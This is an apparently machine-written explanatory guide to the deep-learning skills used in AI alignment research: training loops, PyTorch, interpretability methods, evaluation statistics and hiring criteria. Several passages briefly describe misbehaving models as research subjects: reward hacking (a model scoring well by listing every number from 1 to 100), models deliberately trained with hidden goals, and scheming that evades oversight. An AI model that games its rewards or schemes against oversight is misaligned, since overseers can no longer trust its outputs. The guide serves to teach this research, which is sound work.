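# Practical deep-learning skills for AI alignment research, and how to acquire them

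## Background: why alignment researchers write deep-learning code

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. It makes up a large part of technical AI safety. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a yearly survey by Arb Research, defines technical AI safety as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. AI companies tend to state the aim in terms of their own products. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, sets the goal that the company's models do not cause harm autonomously and behave consistently in line with its constitution, the document that describes how they should act.

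The problem arises because nobody writes the behaviour of a modern AI system line by line. Developers choose a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers), collect data, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit the data. A large network has billions of these numbers, and reading the program that runs it reveals little about how it will behave in untested situations. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) adds a concern about systems more capable than their supervisors, comparing the difficulty to that of a chess novice, who can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves even though a grandmaster easily spots the novice's.

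### From prediction to experiment

For years, people who worried about advanced AI had no advanced AI to examine, and much of their work was mathematics, philosophy and forecasting. That changed with large language models, which are networks that produce text. OpenAI released one, GPT-3, in 2020. A year later, Andy Jones of Anthropic wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that AI safety had "suddenly developed an empirical subfield". He said GPT-3 might be harmless in itself but might already have some of the faults that people feared in later systems, in which case researchers could study those faults and test remedies.

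This reasoning is weaker if the faults of weak models differ from the faults that will matter in strong ones. Anthropic supports experiments because the range of possible systems and failures is too wide to explore by thought alone, and a theorist can easily focus on a problem that never arises and miss one that does. But the company also expects some problems to appear only once systems understand their own situation well enough to deceive people, and it concludes that safety research needs access to the largest models. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it builds and sells such models, and it concedes that the research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. The argument for experiments does not depend on the argument for using the largest models.

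Anthropic sorts its experimental work by purpose. "Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" research checks whether such methods work, for example through evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) or mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained network).

Some alignment research is still theoretical, and the *Shallow review* has a branch for it. That branch includes agent foundations, which tries to make ideas such as agency and optimisation mathematically precise. The review lists 10 outputs under that heading for the year, against 57 for red-teaming (attacking current models to see what they do) and 44 for one family of interpretability methods. These counts are rough. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry and say they mostly catch work that already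 fits into a paper, and one reader found invented titles in the entry on their own research. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that most of the published work is empirical.

### A network with three parameters

Experimental work of either kind starts from a trained network, and a very small one is enough to show what training is. Take a network that receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns one:

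output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The adjustable numbers w₁, w₂ and b are the **parameters**. The weights, w₁ and w₂, multiply the inputs, and the bias, b, is added to the result. Suppose the parameters start at 0.5, −0.5 and 0, and one training example has inputs 1 and 2 and the correct answer 1. The network's output is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 + 0 = −0.5.

Programmers keep all these numbers in **tensors**, which are arrays with any number of dimensions, such as a single number, a list, a table or a stack of tables. The two inputs form a list of length 2, and a batch of 64 cases forms a table of 64 rows and 2 columns. A graphics processor (GPU), a chip built for doing many calculations in parallel, can handle the whole table at once.

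The **loss** is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is the square of the error, here (−0.5 − 1)² = 2.25.

The **gradient** measures how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. For a squared error, the chain rule gives 2 × (output − target) × input for each weight and 2 × (output − target) for the bias. The results are −3 for w₁, −6 for w₂ and −3 for b. All three are negative, so raising any of the parameters slightly would lower the loss. A small change in w₂ affects the loss twice as much as the same change in w₁ because w₂'s input is twice as large.

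In a **training step** the program moves every parameter a short way against its gradient. The programmer controls the distance by setting a multiplier called the learning rate. With a rate of 0.05 the parameters become 0.65, −0.2 and 0.15, the output rises to 0.4, and the loss falls from 2.25 to 0.36. With a rate of 0.2 the same step overshoots, so the output rises to 3.1 and the loss grows to 4.41. Training repeats this step, usually many thousands of times, on different batches of data.

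The step is the same in real networks, which stack many such layers with a simple non-linear function between them. Without that function, the stack would be equivalent to a single layer.

### What the framework does

Working out three gradients by hand takes a minute, but nobody can do it for a billion parameters. Deep-learning frameworks exist largely to do this work. They are software libraries that store tensors, run networks on them and compute gradients automatically. The best known in research is PyTorch. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *PyTorch*, describe it as a combination of array programming, automatic differentiation and GPU support in Python.

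The heart of a training program in PyTorch is five lines, which PyTorch's *Optimizing Model Parameters*, a beginners' tutorial, places inside a loop over batches of data:

```python
pred = model(x)            # run the network on a batch of inputs
loss = loss_fn(pred, y)    # compare its outputs with the right answers
loss.backward()            # compute the gradient of every parameter
optimizer.step()           # move every parameter against its gradient
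optimizer.zero_grad()      # reset the gradients to zero
```

The third line applies the chain rule, as above. While the network runs, PyTorch records every operation on the tensors, here two multiplications, some additions, a subtraction and a square. `backward` then goes through this record from the loss back to the parameters, multiplying the derivatives together. Paszke and colleagues chose this direction, known as reverse mode, because it suits functions with many inputs and a single output. A loss is a single number that depends on every parameter, so one backward pass yields all the gradients.

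The last line matters because PyTorch adds each new gradient to whatever it has already stored. PyTorch's *Automatic Differentiation with torch.autograd* shows that a second identical call to `backward` doubles every stored gradient. If the programmer of the three-parameter network forgets to reset the gradients, the second training step uses the old ones plus the new ones. The output then goes from 0.4 to 1.66 instead of 0.76, and the loss ends at 0.44 instead of 0.06. PyTorch reports no error, because programmers sometimes want gradients to add up. This is a small example of a silent bug, an error that lets the code run and produce plausible numbers while computing the wrong thing.

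The beginners' tutorial applies the same five lines to a network that sorts small pictures of clothing into ten classes. The network's three layers have 669,706 parameters in total. After one pass through the 60,000 training pictures, it classifies 43.1% of the test pictures correctly, and after ten passes, 70.3%. The whole run takes a little over a minute.

PyTorch also lets a programmer look inside a network as it runs. Several earlier frameworks, among them Theano and the original TensorFlow, built a fixed plan of the whole computation before executing it, which helped with speed but made debugging harder. PyTorch executes each line at once, like any other Python program, so a researcher can pause anywhere and print or plot the numbers. Paszke and colleagues were willing to trade 10% of speed for a much simpler library to use, but not 100%. They chose line-by-line execution for debugging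 and flexibility, but alignment researchers also rely on it to read a network's internal numbers, or to overwrite them and see what changes.

### From the small network to a language model

Four more terms come up throughout alignment research, and all of them build on the training loop.

A **transformer** is the kind of network used in today's large language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers. In these layers, an operation called attention combines the numbers for one token with those of the tokens before it. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was 25% and 0.69 if it was 50%.

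**Fine-tuning** means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller and more specific set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Without further training, a model merely continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two large models responded to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had no further training, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about other politicians, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through fine-tuning and later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

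**Reinforcement learning** trains a model on scores instead of right answers. The model produces something (a move in a game, a reply to a question), a scoring rule assigns it a reward, and the update makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The rule can be as simple as a program that checks the answer to a sum.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF) is used for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a reply is considerate. Lambert divides the basic recipe into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's judgements about which of two replies is better, and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives each reply a score r. The usual loss is −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1, and the loss shrinks as the preferred reply's score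 rises relative to the other's. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and Lambert warns that training too hard against it produces replies that score well without being good. RLHF made ChatGPT possible and has obvious commercial value, so people in AI safety have argued over whether developing it counted as safety research, as Anthropic holds it did.

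All of this uses the same five lines, with different data and a different loss. Reinforcement learning adds a stage before them, in which the model generates the text it will learn from.

### Who writes the code

Organisations divide this work among three job titles. In Chip Huyen's *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, the rough distinction is that a research scientist comes up with the ideas and a research engineer sets up and runs the experiments that test them, though on some teams there is no difference. The scientist's job typically requires a doctorate or first-author papers at leading conferences. A software engineer works on the tools that everyone else uses. Charlie Rogers-Smith's 2022 guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* gives the examples of writing software to run networks too large for one GPU and tidying a codebase so that new experiments take less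 time.

Rogers-Smith took his account of the roles almost entirely from a careers FAQ by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. It divides the work between research leads and research contributors, which is more useful than dividing it by job title. Leads add value mainly by choosing good projects and contributors by carrying projects out quickly, though leads still need some skill at execution and contributors some judgement about what to try next. At the time, the AI company DeepMind called the two roles scientist and engineer and required a doctorate only for scientists, but engineers could also lead projects if they persuaded their manager and colleagues. Most project leads elsewhere also had doctorates, but Rogers-Smith counted ten who had none and whose work clearly deserved funding.

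Other employers have largely dropped the distinction. In its advertisement for a research engineer, FAR.AI, a non-profit, says it organises its team as "Members of Technical Staff", with much overlap between scientist and engineer. Anthropic, advertising the same job in its Alignment Science team, looks for someone who could claim to be both. Jones attributed the trend to the size of the software. Researchers used to write a quick prototype and hand it to engineers to clean up, he said, but experiments on large models needed codebases of hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines, so even the prototype was an engineering job. He was recruiting engineers when he wrote this, and was describing industrial labs. Someone working alone on small networks needs far less code.

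Anyone who wants to enter this work therefore has to find out which practical skills it uses, since training a model, testing it and studying its internals are different activities. They also have to decide whether it is enough to use a framework quickly and confidently, or whether they need to understand what each method computes and why. And they have to choose a way to learn, from building small models alone to joining a supervised project. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input, now produce much research code, so each answer also depends on what a person still needs to be able to do.

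## The practical skills that different kinds of alignment research use

Job titles are a poor guide to what people do all day. Gleave (2020), in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, divided the skills themselves into four sets:

- software engineering, such as building infrastructure and test environments
- machine-learning (ML) implementation, which means turning a research idea into a working model
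- ML research direction, which means having good ideas and designing experiments
- theory, which means building good abstractions and reasoning mathematically

Gleave was a doctoral student at Berkeley at the time and now runs FAR.AI. His document is dated 6 July 2020 but mentions Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, so he must have edited it later.

He says research engineers have a lot of implementation skill and some software engineering, while deep-learning researchers need both implementation and research direction, in varying proportions. Strong software engineers can typically learn ML implementation, though they need time to get used to a very different style of work. Research direction and theory take much longer to learn, and people usually learn them by working with experienced researchers.

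The division is still useful, but it is coarse. Studying a network's internals and training networks both count as "ML implementation", but they require quite different code. Statistics has no obvious place in the scheme, although much evaluation work now depends on it. Coding agents can also now do much of the work in the first two sets, and the work that a person still has to do depends on the area.

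### Interpretability: reading and changing activations

When a transformer processes a text, every layer produces **activations**, which are numbers that depend on the input. The parameters, by contrast, stay fixed after training. Each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny language model that suits beginners, has 12 layers and a list of 768 numbers for each token. A batch of 32 prompts of 10 tokens each therefore gives a tensor of 32 × 10 × 768 numbers after every layer.

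In PyTorch, a researcher can save or overwrite these numbers with a hook, a function that runs each time a chosen part of the network has produced its output.

Mechanistic interpretability requires closer knowledge of the network than most research does. Nanda and Smith write in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* that people doing ordinary machine learning can often treat the model as a black box, whereas an interpretability researcher has to know all its moving parts and how they fit together. They also warn that beginners most often go wrong when manipulating tensors, especially when multiplying them. For example, GPT-2 Small contains weight matrices of 768 rows and 768 columns, and a program can multiply by such a matrix the wrong way round without raising an error, because the dimensions match either way. Nanda and Smith recommend einops and einsum, which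 require the programmer to specify which dimension goes where.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who supervises many newcomers, regarded four techniques as essential in September 2025.

**Activation patching** copies activations from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves one layer's output, then runs the Colosseum prompt with the saved output in place of that layer's own, and checks how far the model has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer shows where the model handles the landmark. A cruder method, ablation, sets activations to zero, but this can also damage whatever the model needs to recognise English or to complete a sentence about a place.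 Patching leaves those abilities intact because the two prompts differ only in the landmark.

A **linear probe** is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. It has the same form as the three-parameter network from the previous section, but with 768 inputs instead of two. If it predicts the property accurately, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

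A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item matches a recognisable concept. Nanda expects beginners to be able to use someone else's trained autoencoder but does not require them to train their own.

**Maximum-activating examples** are the texts on which a neuron or dictionary item activates most strongly. The researcher runs the model on a large collection of texts, sorts them by activation, reads the top ones and guesses what they have in common.

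None of this takes much code, and Nanda does not mind if learners look things up or have an AI model help write it. He cares whether they can explain the core of each technique correctly. To check this, he suggests giving a chatbot the survey *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), describing each technique to it, and asking for corrections. Because chatbots flatter users, he advises learners to pretend that someone else wrote the description.

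Patching shows why he puts the explanation first. Call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the altered prompt "corrupted". A researcher can copy clean activations into the corrupted run to see which ones are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run instead shows which ones the behaviour needs. The code is nearly identical, but Heimersheim and Nanda show that the results can differ completely. Suppose that part C of a network gives the right answer only if parts A and B both work. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, so a researcher who only tries restoring will conclude that A does not matter. Corrupting A alone, however, breaks the answer. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone is enough to bring back the right answer, but corrupting A alone has no effect because B still works.

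Real networks have such spare parts. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, other components compensated for about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed, so it looked less than a third as important as it was. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the measure or the way the prompt is corrupted could also lead to different conclusions about the same model. A coding agent can write any of these variants on request, so the researcher has to know which one answers the question.

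### A steering vector, step by step

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. Nanda lists steering as a nice-to-have technique, but his exercise on it, which aims to make GPT-2 Small sound happier, is a good small example of the whole area because it involves reading activations, changing them and measuring the effect.

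The learner asks a larger language model for 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs GPT-2 Small on all of them and saves the residual stream at a middle layer. Averaging over each set of prompts gives a list of 768 numbers, and the steering vector is the happy average minus the sad one.

For example, subtracting a sad average of (0.5, 0.5, 1.5) from a happy average of (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) gives the vector (1.5, 0, −0.5). The middle number, which might reflect that all the prompts are in English, cancels because it is the same for both moods. Any difference between the two sets of prompts besides mood also stays in the vector, so if the happy prompts are mostly about holidays, the vector will partly represent holidays.

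While the model generates new text, the program adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at the same layer. In simplified code, in which `mean_activations` and `generate` each stand for a few more lines:

```python
happy = mean_activations(happy_prompts, layer=6)   # 768 numbers
sad = mean_activations(sad_prompts, layer=6)       # 768 numbers
vector = happy - sad

def steer(module, inputs, output):
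    return output + coefficient * vector           # replaces the layer's output

handle = model.layers[6].register_forward_hook(steer)
text = generate(model, "My week so far has been")
handle.remove()                                    # stop steering
```

Finally, the learner has a larger model rate how happy the text sounds with and without steering. Steering should raise the ratings. Nanda warns that the result depends heavily on the coefficient, so the learner should try many values. If the coefficient is too small, steering has no visible effect, and if it is too large, the text tends to turn into nonsense.

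The program can go wrong in several ways without crashing. Nanda advises leaving the first token of each prompt out of the averages, because its activations are often abnormally large. The filler tokens that programs add to make all prompts in a batch the same length must be left out too. If the last line is missing, the hook stays in place, so the texts that the learner generates next "without steering" are also steered, and steering seems to have no effect.

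A coding agent could write all of this in minutes and would probably avoid the last mistake. Unless someone asks, it is less likely to point out that the happy prompts are all about holidays, or to check whether a random vector of the same length also changes the ratings.

### Training-based work

Fine-tuning uses the five-line loop from the previous section, but most of the effort goes into the data. Researchers put each example into the model's chat format, with markers for where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. They usually also exclude the user's words from the loss, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. If that exclusion is off by a few tokens, the loss still falls, so the mistake is easy to miss. Researchers also hold back some examples for testing, try several learning rates, and compare the result with the original model on unrelated tasks,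 because fine-tuning can damage other abilities.

Memory soon becomes a problem when training larger models. At ordinary precision, each parameter takes 4 bytes. Its gradient takes another 4, and Adam, a popular optimiser, keeps two running averages for each parameter, which take 8 more. Training a model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 gigabytes, not counting the memory used to process tokens, while an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, typically has 80.

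One solution, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original parameters and trains small additions to them. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters. LoRA adds two 4,096 × 16 matrices alongside it, with a total of 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% as many. The frozen parameters need no gradients or averages, and at 2 bytes each they take up 14 gigabytes.

The other solution is to spread the work over several GPUs, which requires the infrastructure skills on Gleave's list. The programmer has to split the model or the data, keep the copies synchronized, and save progress so that one failed machine does not ruin a week's run. Using several GPUs can also introduce new silent bugs. For example, if eight GPUs each process 64 examples, every update averages over 512, and a learning rate that suited 64 may no longer be right.

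Work on reward models and reinforcement learning requires more checking. A reward model that has learned nothing gives both replies the same score, so the loss from the previous section is −log σ(0), or 0.69. A researcher can check the first reported loss against this value. If the loss falls as expected but the model scores the worse replies higher, someone has probably swapped the labels.

In reinforcement learning, a mistake in the scoring rule also changes the text that the model learns from next. For example, a rule that only checks whether a reply contains the right number also rewards a model for listing every number from 1 to 100. The reward curve looks excellent, so researchers have to read the replies to find the mistake.

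A small project can avoid most of this. Patching and steering need no training, and a probe on GPT-2 Small trains in seconds. Nanda recommends dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, over mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction at a time but are larger and so need more GPUs. Studying the effects of training may not require training a model either, because researchers have published "model organisms", which they deliberately trained to have a hidden goal or a false belief so that others can try to detect it. A learner who wants to train something can use LoRA on a small model and replace the reward model with a program that checks answers. Experience with many GPUs matters to industrial labs, but a beginner's mistakes with them waste time and money spent on rented hardware.

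### Evaluations

Evaluation work usually requires the least knowledge of a network's internals. The researcher uses the model through an API, an interface that takes text and returns text, and may never work with tensors. The code sends hundreds of requests, retries those that fail, saves every reply and extracts the answer. The extraction step needs checking because a program that looks for "B" will mark "(b)" as wrong.

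To test what a model can do over many steps, the researcher builds an agent around it. A program gives the model a task and a set of tools, runs the model's commands in an isolated environment, sends back the output, and repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit. Building the agent is ordinary software engineering, but if the environment lacks a file the task needs or the time limit is too short, the model fails for reasons unrelated to its ability.

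Good test questions are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a test on legal contracts whose 510 labelled documents cost an estimated $2 million, and finds that specialised benchmarks now often have only tens or hundreds of examples per task. Running agents costs money too, so *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) used only a sample of the available tasks. Its 95% intervals ranged from ±1 to ±14 points, and an evaluation with an interval of ±14 can easily miss a ten-point difference between two models. The paper nevertheless concludes from its figures that the performance trends reflect genuine differences.

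### How precise is a score of 70%?

Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, and asks how far the score would move with a different draw. For answers that are either right or wrong, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 0.032

or about 3.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63.6% to 76.4%. If someone repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true score. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, because n stands under a square root.

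Suppose a second model gets 150 of the same 200 questions right, or 75%. From the totals alone, the difference is 5 points with an interval of ±8.7, so it could easily be noise. Because both models answered the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question. If they disagree on just 18 questions, and the second model is right on 14 of them and the first on 4, the interval shrinks to ±4.1 and no longer includes zero. With the same totals but enough additional disagreement, it would include zero again. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs to have saved each model's result on every question.

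It also helps to calculate beforehand how small a gap between models a test can reliably detect. In Miller's example with 198 questions and two models that agree much less, a test with one answer per question can reliably detect only a gap of 13.2 points or more. Ten answers per question lower that threshold to 7.5 points.

Repeated answers to the same question do not count as extra questions. *SpatialBench* (2025) ran each of its 146 tasks three times, averaged each task's results, and computed the error from the 146 averages. Treating all 438 attempts as independent could have understated the error by a factor of up to 1.7. Questions about a shared text cause the same problem. In a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 when he accounted for the grouping and 0.44 when he did not.

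*AdaPlanBench* (2026) still uses the simple formula, applying it to 307 test cases, but the formula fails on small tests. If a model gets 20 out of 20, it gives an error of zero, as though the model could never fail. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is available in a standard Python library and gives 84% to 100% for the perfect score. For 140 out of 200, the Wilson interval is 63.3% to 75.9%, close to the simple formula's result, so the choice of formula hardly matters at that size.

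Researchers who use a language model as a judge often check it against human raters, find good agreement, and then run their statistics on its scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that this can produce false findings, and that for many measures of agreement the risk is greatest when agreement is almost perfect. In one demonstration, a real judge in "substantial agreement" with people produces a false result that looks highly significant. A judge that slightly favours long replies, for instance, can agree with people on most items and still bias every comparison towards the system that writes more, and collecting more scores only makes the wrong result look more certain.

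Arawjo suggests having people label a random subset, using their labels to estimate the judge's error, and correcting the result. Suppose the judge's average over 1,000 replies is 7.4, and people score a random 50 of those replies 0.3 lower on average than the judge did. The simplest correction subtracts 0.3 from the judge's average, giving 7.1. The error bar on the corrected average must also include the uncertainty from having only 50 human labels. The happiness ratings in the steering exercise need correcting in the same way.

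Arawjo has also released a program that picks the right method from a spreadsheet of results, and a coding agent can apply the formulas, so nobody needs to memorise them. But someone has to know that the questions came in groups, or that the judge needs human labels, because nobody can tell this from the scores alone. Arawjo reports that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers contain any statistics.

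### Theory

Theoretical work may need no deep-learning framework. Gleave describes agent foundations and computational learning theory (the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from data) as primarily abstraction and mathematical reasoning. The 80,000 Hours career guide *AI safety technical research* suggests that theoretical alignment research will probably suit people with a very strong background in maths or theoretical computer science, and it sets no programming requirement for them. A theorist may still want to run a short simulation to look for a counterexample before attempting a proof, and plain Python is enough for that. PyTorch becomes useful if the theory predicts something about trained networks and the theorist wants to test it personally.

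### What the areas share

*New career review AI safety technical research*, the version of the 80,000 Hours guide posted on the forum LessWrong, describes programming as central to all empirical work. Project leads program less and need more research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The other skills needed vary with the kind of work.

| Skill | Interpretability | Training | Evaluations | Theory |
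|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | yes | yes | yes | sometimes |
| Tensor operations | yes | yes | rarely | rarely |
| Gradients and optimisers | for probes and similar tools | yes | rarely | rarely |
| Details of the architecture | yes | some | rarely | rarely |
| Infrastructure | rarely | for large runs | for agents | no |
| Error bars | yes | yes | yes | rarely |
| Proofs | rarely | rarely | rarely | yes |

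Statistics is useful beyond evaluations, because every experiment on a neural network produces noisy numbers. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), a study of models with parts disabled, includes a checklist that covers whether the paper reports error bars, what variation they capture (such as different data splits or random starting values), and whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error. For the 200 questions above, the standard deviation of a single answer is 46 points and the standard error of the score is 3.2, so confusing the two makes the error bar wrong by a factor of 14.

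Coding agents change the relative importance of the skills in the table. In *ML Safety Research Advice*, Gabe M (2024) expected engineering skill to lose value as AI systems learned to write code, but thought knowledge of deep learning would remain useful for deciding which experiments to run. Nanda saw the people he supervised improve greatly over about half a year and attributed much of this to better AI models. These are two practitioners' impressions, and neither measured the effect. There is firmer evidence that statistical judgement matters. In Arawjo's demonstration, the researchers combined several judges, kept separate data for validation and had two people score a random subset, but still reached a false conclusion because they ran the wrong test on the scores.

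## What employers and fellowships ask for, and how they test it

Applicants can easily confuse the skills that the work uses, the skills that employers list in adverts, and the skills that decide who gets the job. Anyone who trains models handles tensors every day, yet Anthropic's advert for alignment researchers mentions neither tensors nor any deep-learning framework. An employer may leave out a skill because it seems obvious, or because a good programmer can learn it in the first month. Hiring managers also say they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the applicant.

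### Earlier thresholds

For some years, the standards that people in the field gave applicants were simple and all measured programming ability. 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a guide for programmers who wanted to join safety teams, set the level at "could pass a Google software engineering interview". Some engineering jobs on those teams required no machine learning. For the others, the guide recommended spending at least 200 hours implementing and debugging well-known algorithms, and advised against using that time for wide reading or original research.

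Its example was Daniel Ziegler, who had strong software skills but only basic ML knowledge in January 2018. He asked the head of OpenAI's safety team what to learn, studied deep reinforcement learning full-time with a housemate for about six weeks, and then interviewed and got a job on the team.

In 2021 Andy Jones, recruiting for Anthropic, proposed a test closer to the job. He wanted to hear from anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major ML library or fix a serious bug in it. Programmers submit such a change as a pull request, which the library's maintainers review before accepting it. Jones reasoned that someone who could change PyTorch could probably change Anthropic's own code. He also asked people for their considered views on AI and the future.

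In 2022, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* quoted DeepMind's rough test for research engineers, which was whether the applicant could reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours. Applicants who could, and whose interests matched the team's, would probably get an interview.

These thresholds were a guide to when to apply, not a prediction of who would be hired. They were also based on the assumption that applicants had written the code they submitted. Someone can now use a coding agent to produce a pull request they can't explain.

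### What current adverts list

Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* asks for significant experience in software, ML or research engineering, some experience contributing to empirical AI research, and some familiarity with technical safety research. It lists research papers only as extras. It also asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. A June 2026 copy, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), has the same list.

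Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which a model appears aligned while pursuing other aims and evading oversight. Its advert for a *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* lists six strengths, including fast experimental work and experience of training language models by reinforcement learning. Apollo expects a successful candidate to excel at one or more of them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, describes two sets of skills, research execution and software engineering, in its March 2026 advert for a "Member of Technical Staff" (METR, 2026).

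Two British public-sector job adverts are more specific. In *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) seeks engineers for its Model Transparency team. *Research Engineer*, a civil-service posting, also lists testing, documentation and reproducibility among its essential criteria.

| Skill | Asked for | A plus, or one of several strengths | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
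| Python | Anthropic (all interviews), Apollo Research (all its code), AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (production quality) | – | METR |
| A framework such as PyTorch | AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the civil service's *Research Engineer* | – | Anthropic, Apollo Research, METR |
| Large-scale training or experiments | AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (large models in some capacity, such as evaluating them), the civil service's *Research Engineer* (experiments at scale) | Anthropic (reinforcement learning, computing clusters), Apollo Research (reinforcement learning on language models) | METR |
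| Publications | – | Anthropic | Apollo Research, METR |

Civil Service rules require the *Research Engineer* posting to list every criterion that the interviewers will use. Private employers can leave PyTorch out of the advert and still ask about it in the interview, so frameworks may matter outside government even when adverts don't mention them.

In 2025 METR advertised for people with either a strong ML publication record or several years of solving hard ML problems. Its 2026 advert doesn't mention publications, but by then METR was hiring mainly for a team that improves and runs its existing evaluations, so the change is weak evidence of how much papers matter for other research jobs.

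A 2024 METR advert is more useful to a learner because it describes what good execution involves. Candidates should be able to tell signal from noise, notice when results look wrong, and know where bugs tend to go unnoticed in ML experiments.

Apollo Research now expects applicants to use coding agents. *Careers at Apollo* lists fluent daily use of AI tools among the qualities the company wants in all staff. For technical roles, the company prefers production-grade engineering to "academic scripting". In its job advert for scheming research, it says strong software engineering still goes with effective execution "even in an era of AI agents". It gives no figures to support this, but it has little reason to ask for a skill it no longer finds useful.

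### What hiring managers say

The best evidence on what gets people hired comes from MATS, a fellowship that places junior researchers with experienced mentors. Its staff have twice interviewed people in the field about the talent they need.

For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others. They sorted researchers into three types:

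- **Iterators** run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one.
- **Connectors** link theory with experiment and start new lines of research.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to follow the research but contribute most by managing people and projects.

Safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted Iterators, as did organisations with fewer than 10 staff. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff had a greater need for Amplifiers. Hardly anyone wanted Connectors, partly because most small organisations exist to pursue the ideas of the Connector who founded them. Almost every job at the largest companies, with their huge codebases, also required strong software development skills.

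A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied that managers were the team's most important hire at the time, and that the study underrated research engineers, without whom one of the team's main papers would have been impossible. Another reader compared the question about Connectors to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The second objection is more serious, because interviews with existing organisations show only which vacancies they have, and a field may need new ideas that none of them is hiring for.

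For the successor study, MATS Research conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The study's central finding is a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations become extremely selective and hire people who need little supervision.

They put the most trust in having worked with the applicant directly, or in a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. According to the study, they learn far more from this than from credentials, interviews or even publications. An ordinary academic reference counts for little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowships help because a mentor sees the applicant work for months, but three months is often too short to show whether the applicant can do research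 independently or does well only under close supervision.

The interviewees still wanted more of the ML training that bootcamps provide. They also saw a lack of several skills that are hard to practise alone: navigating a large production codebase, working with other teams, and judging whether code needs to last a week or several years. Research taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop.

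Coding agents seem to have raised these demands. Interviewees reported that experienced engineers recognise when an agent's design is bad and tell it what to change, whereas junior engineers often accept the output and build on it until someone has to rewrite everything. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior execution work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments.

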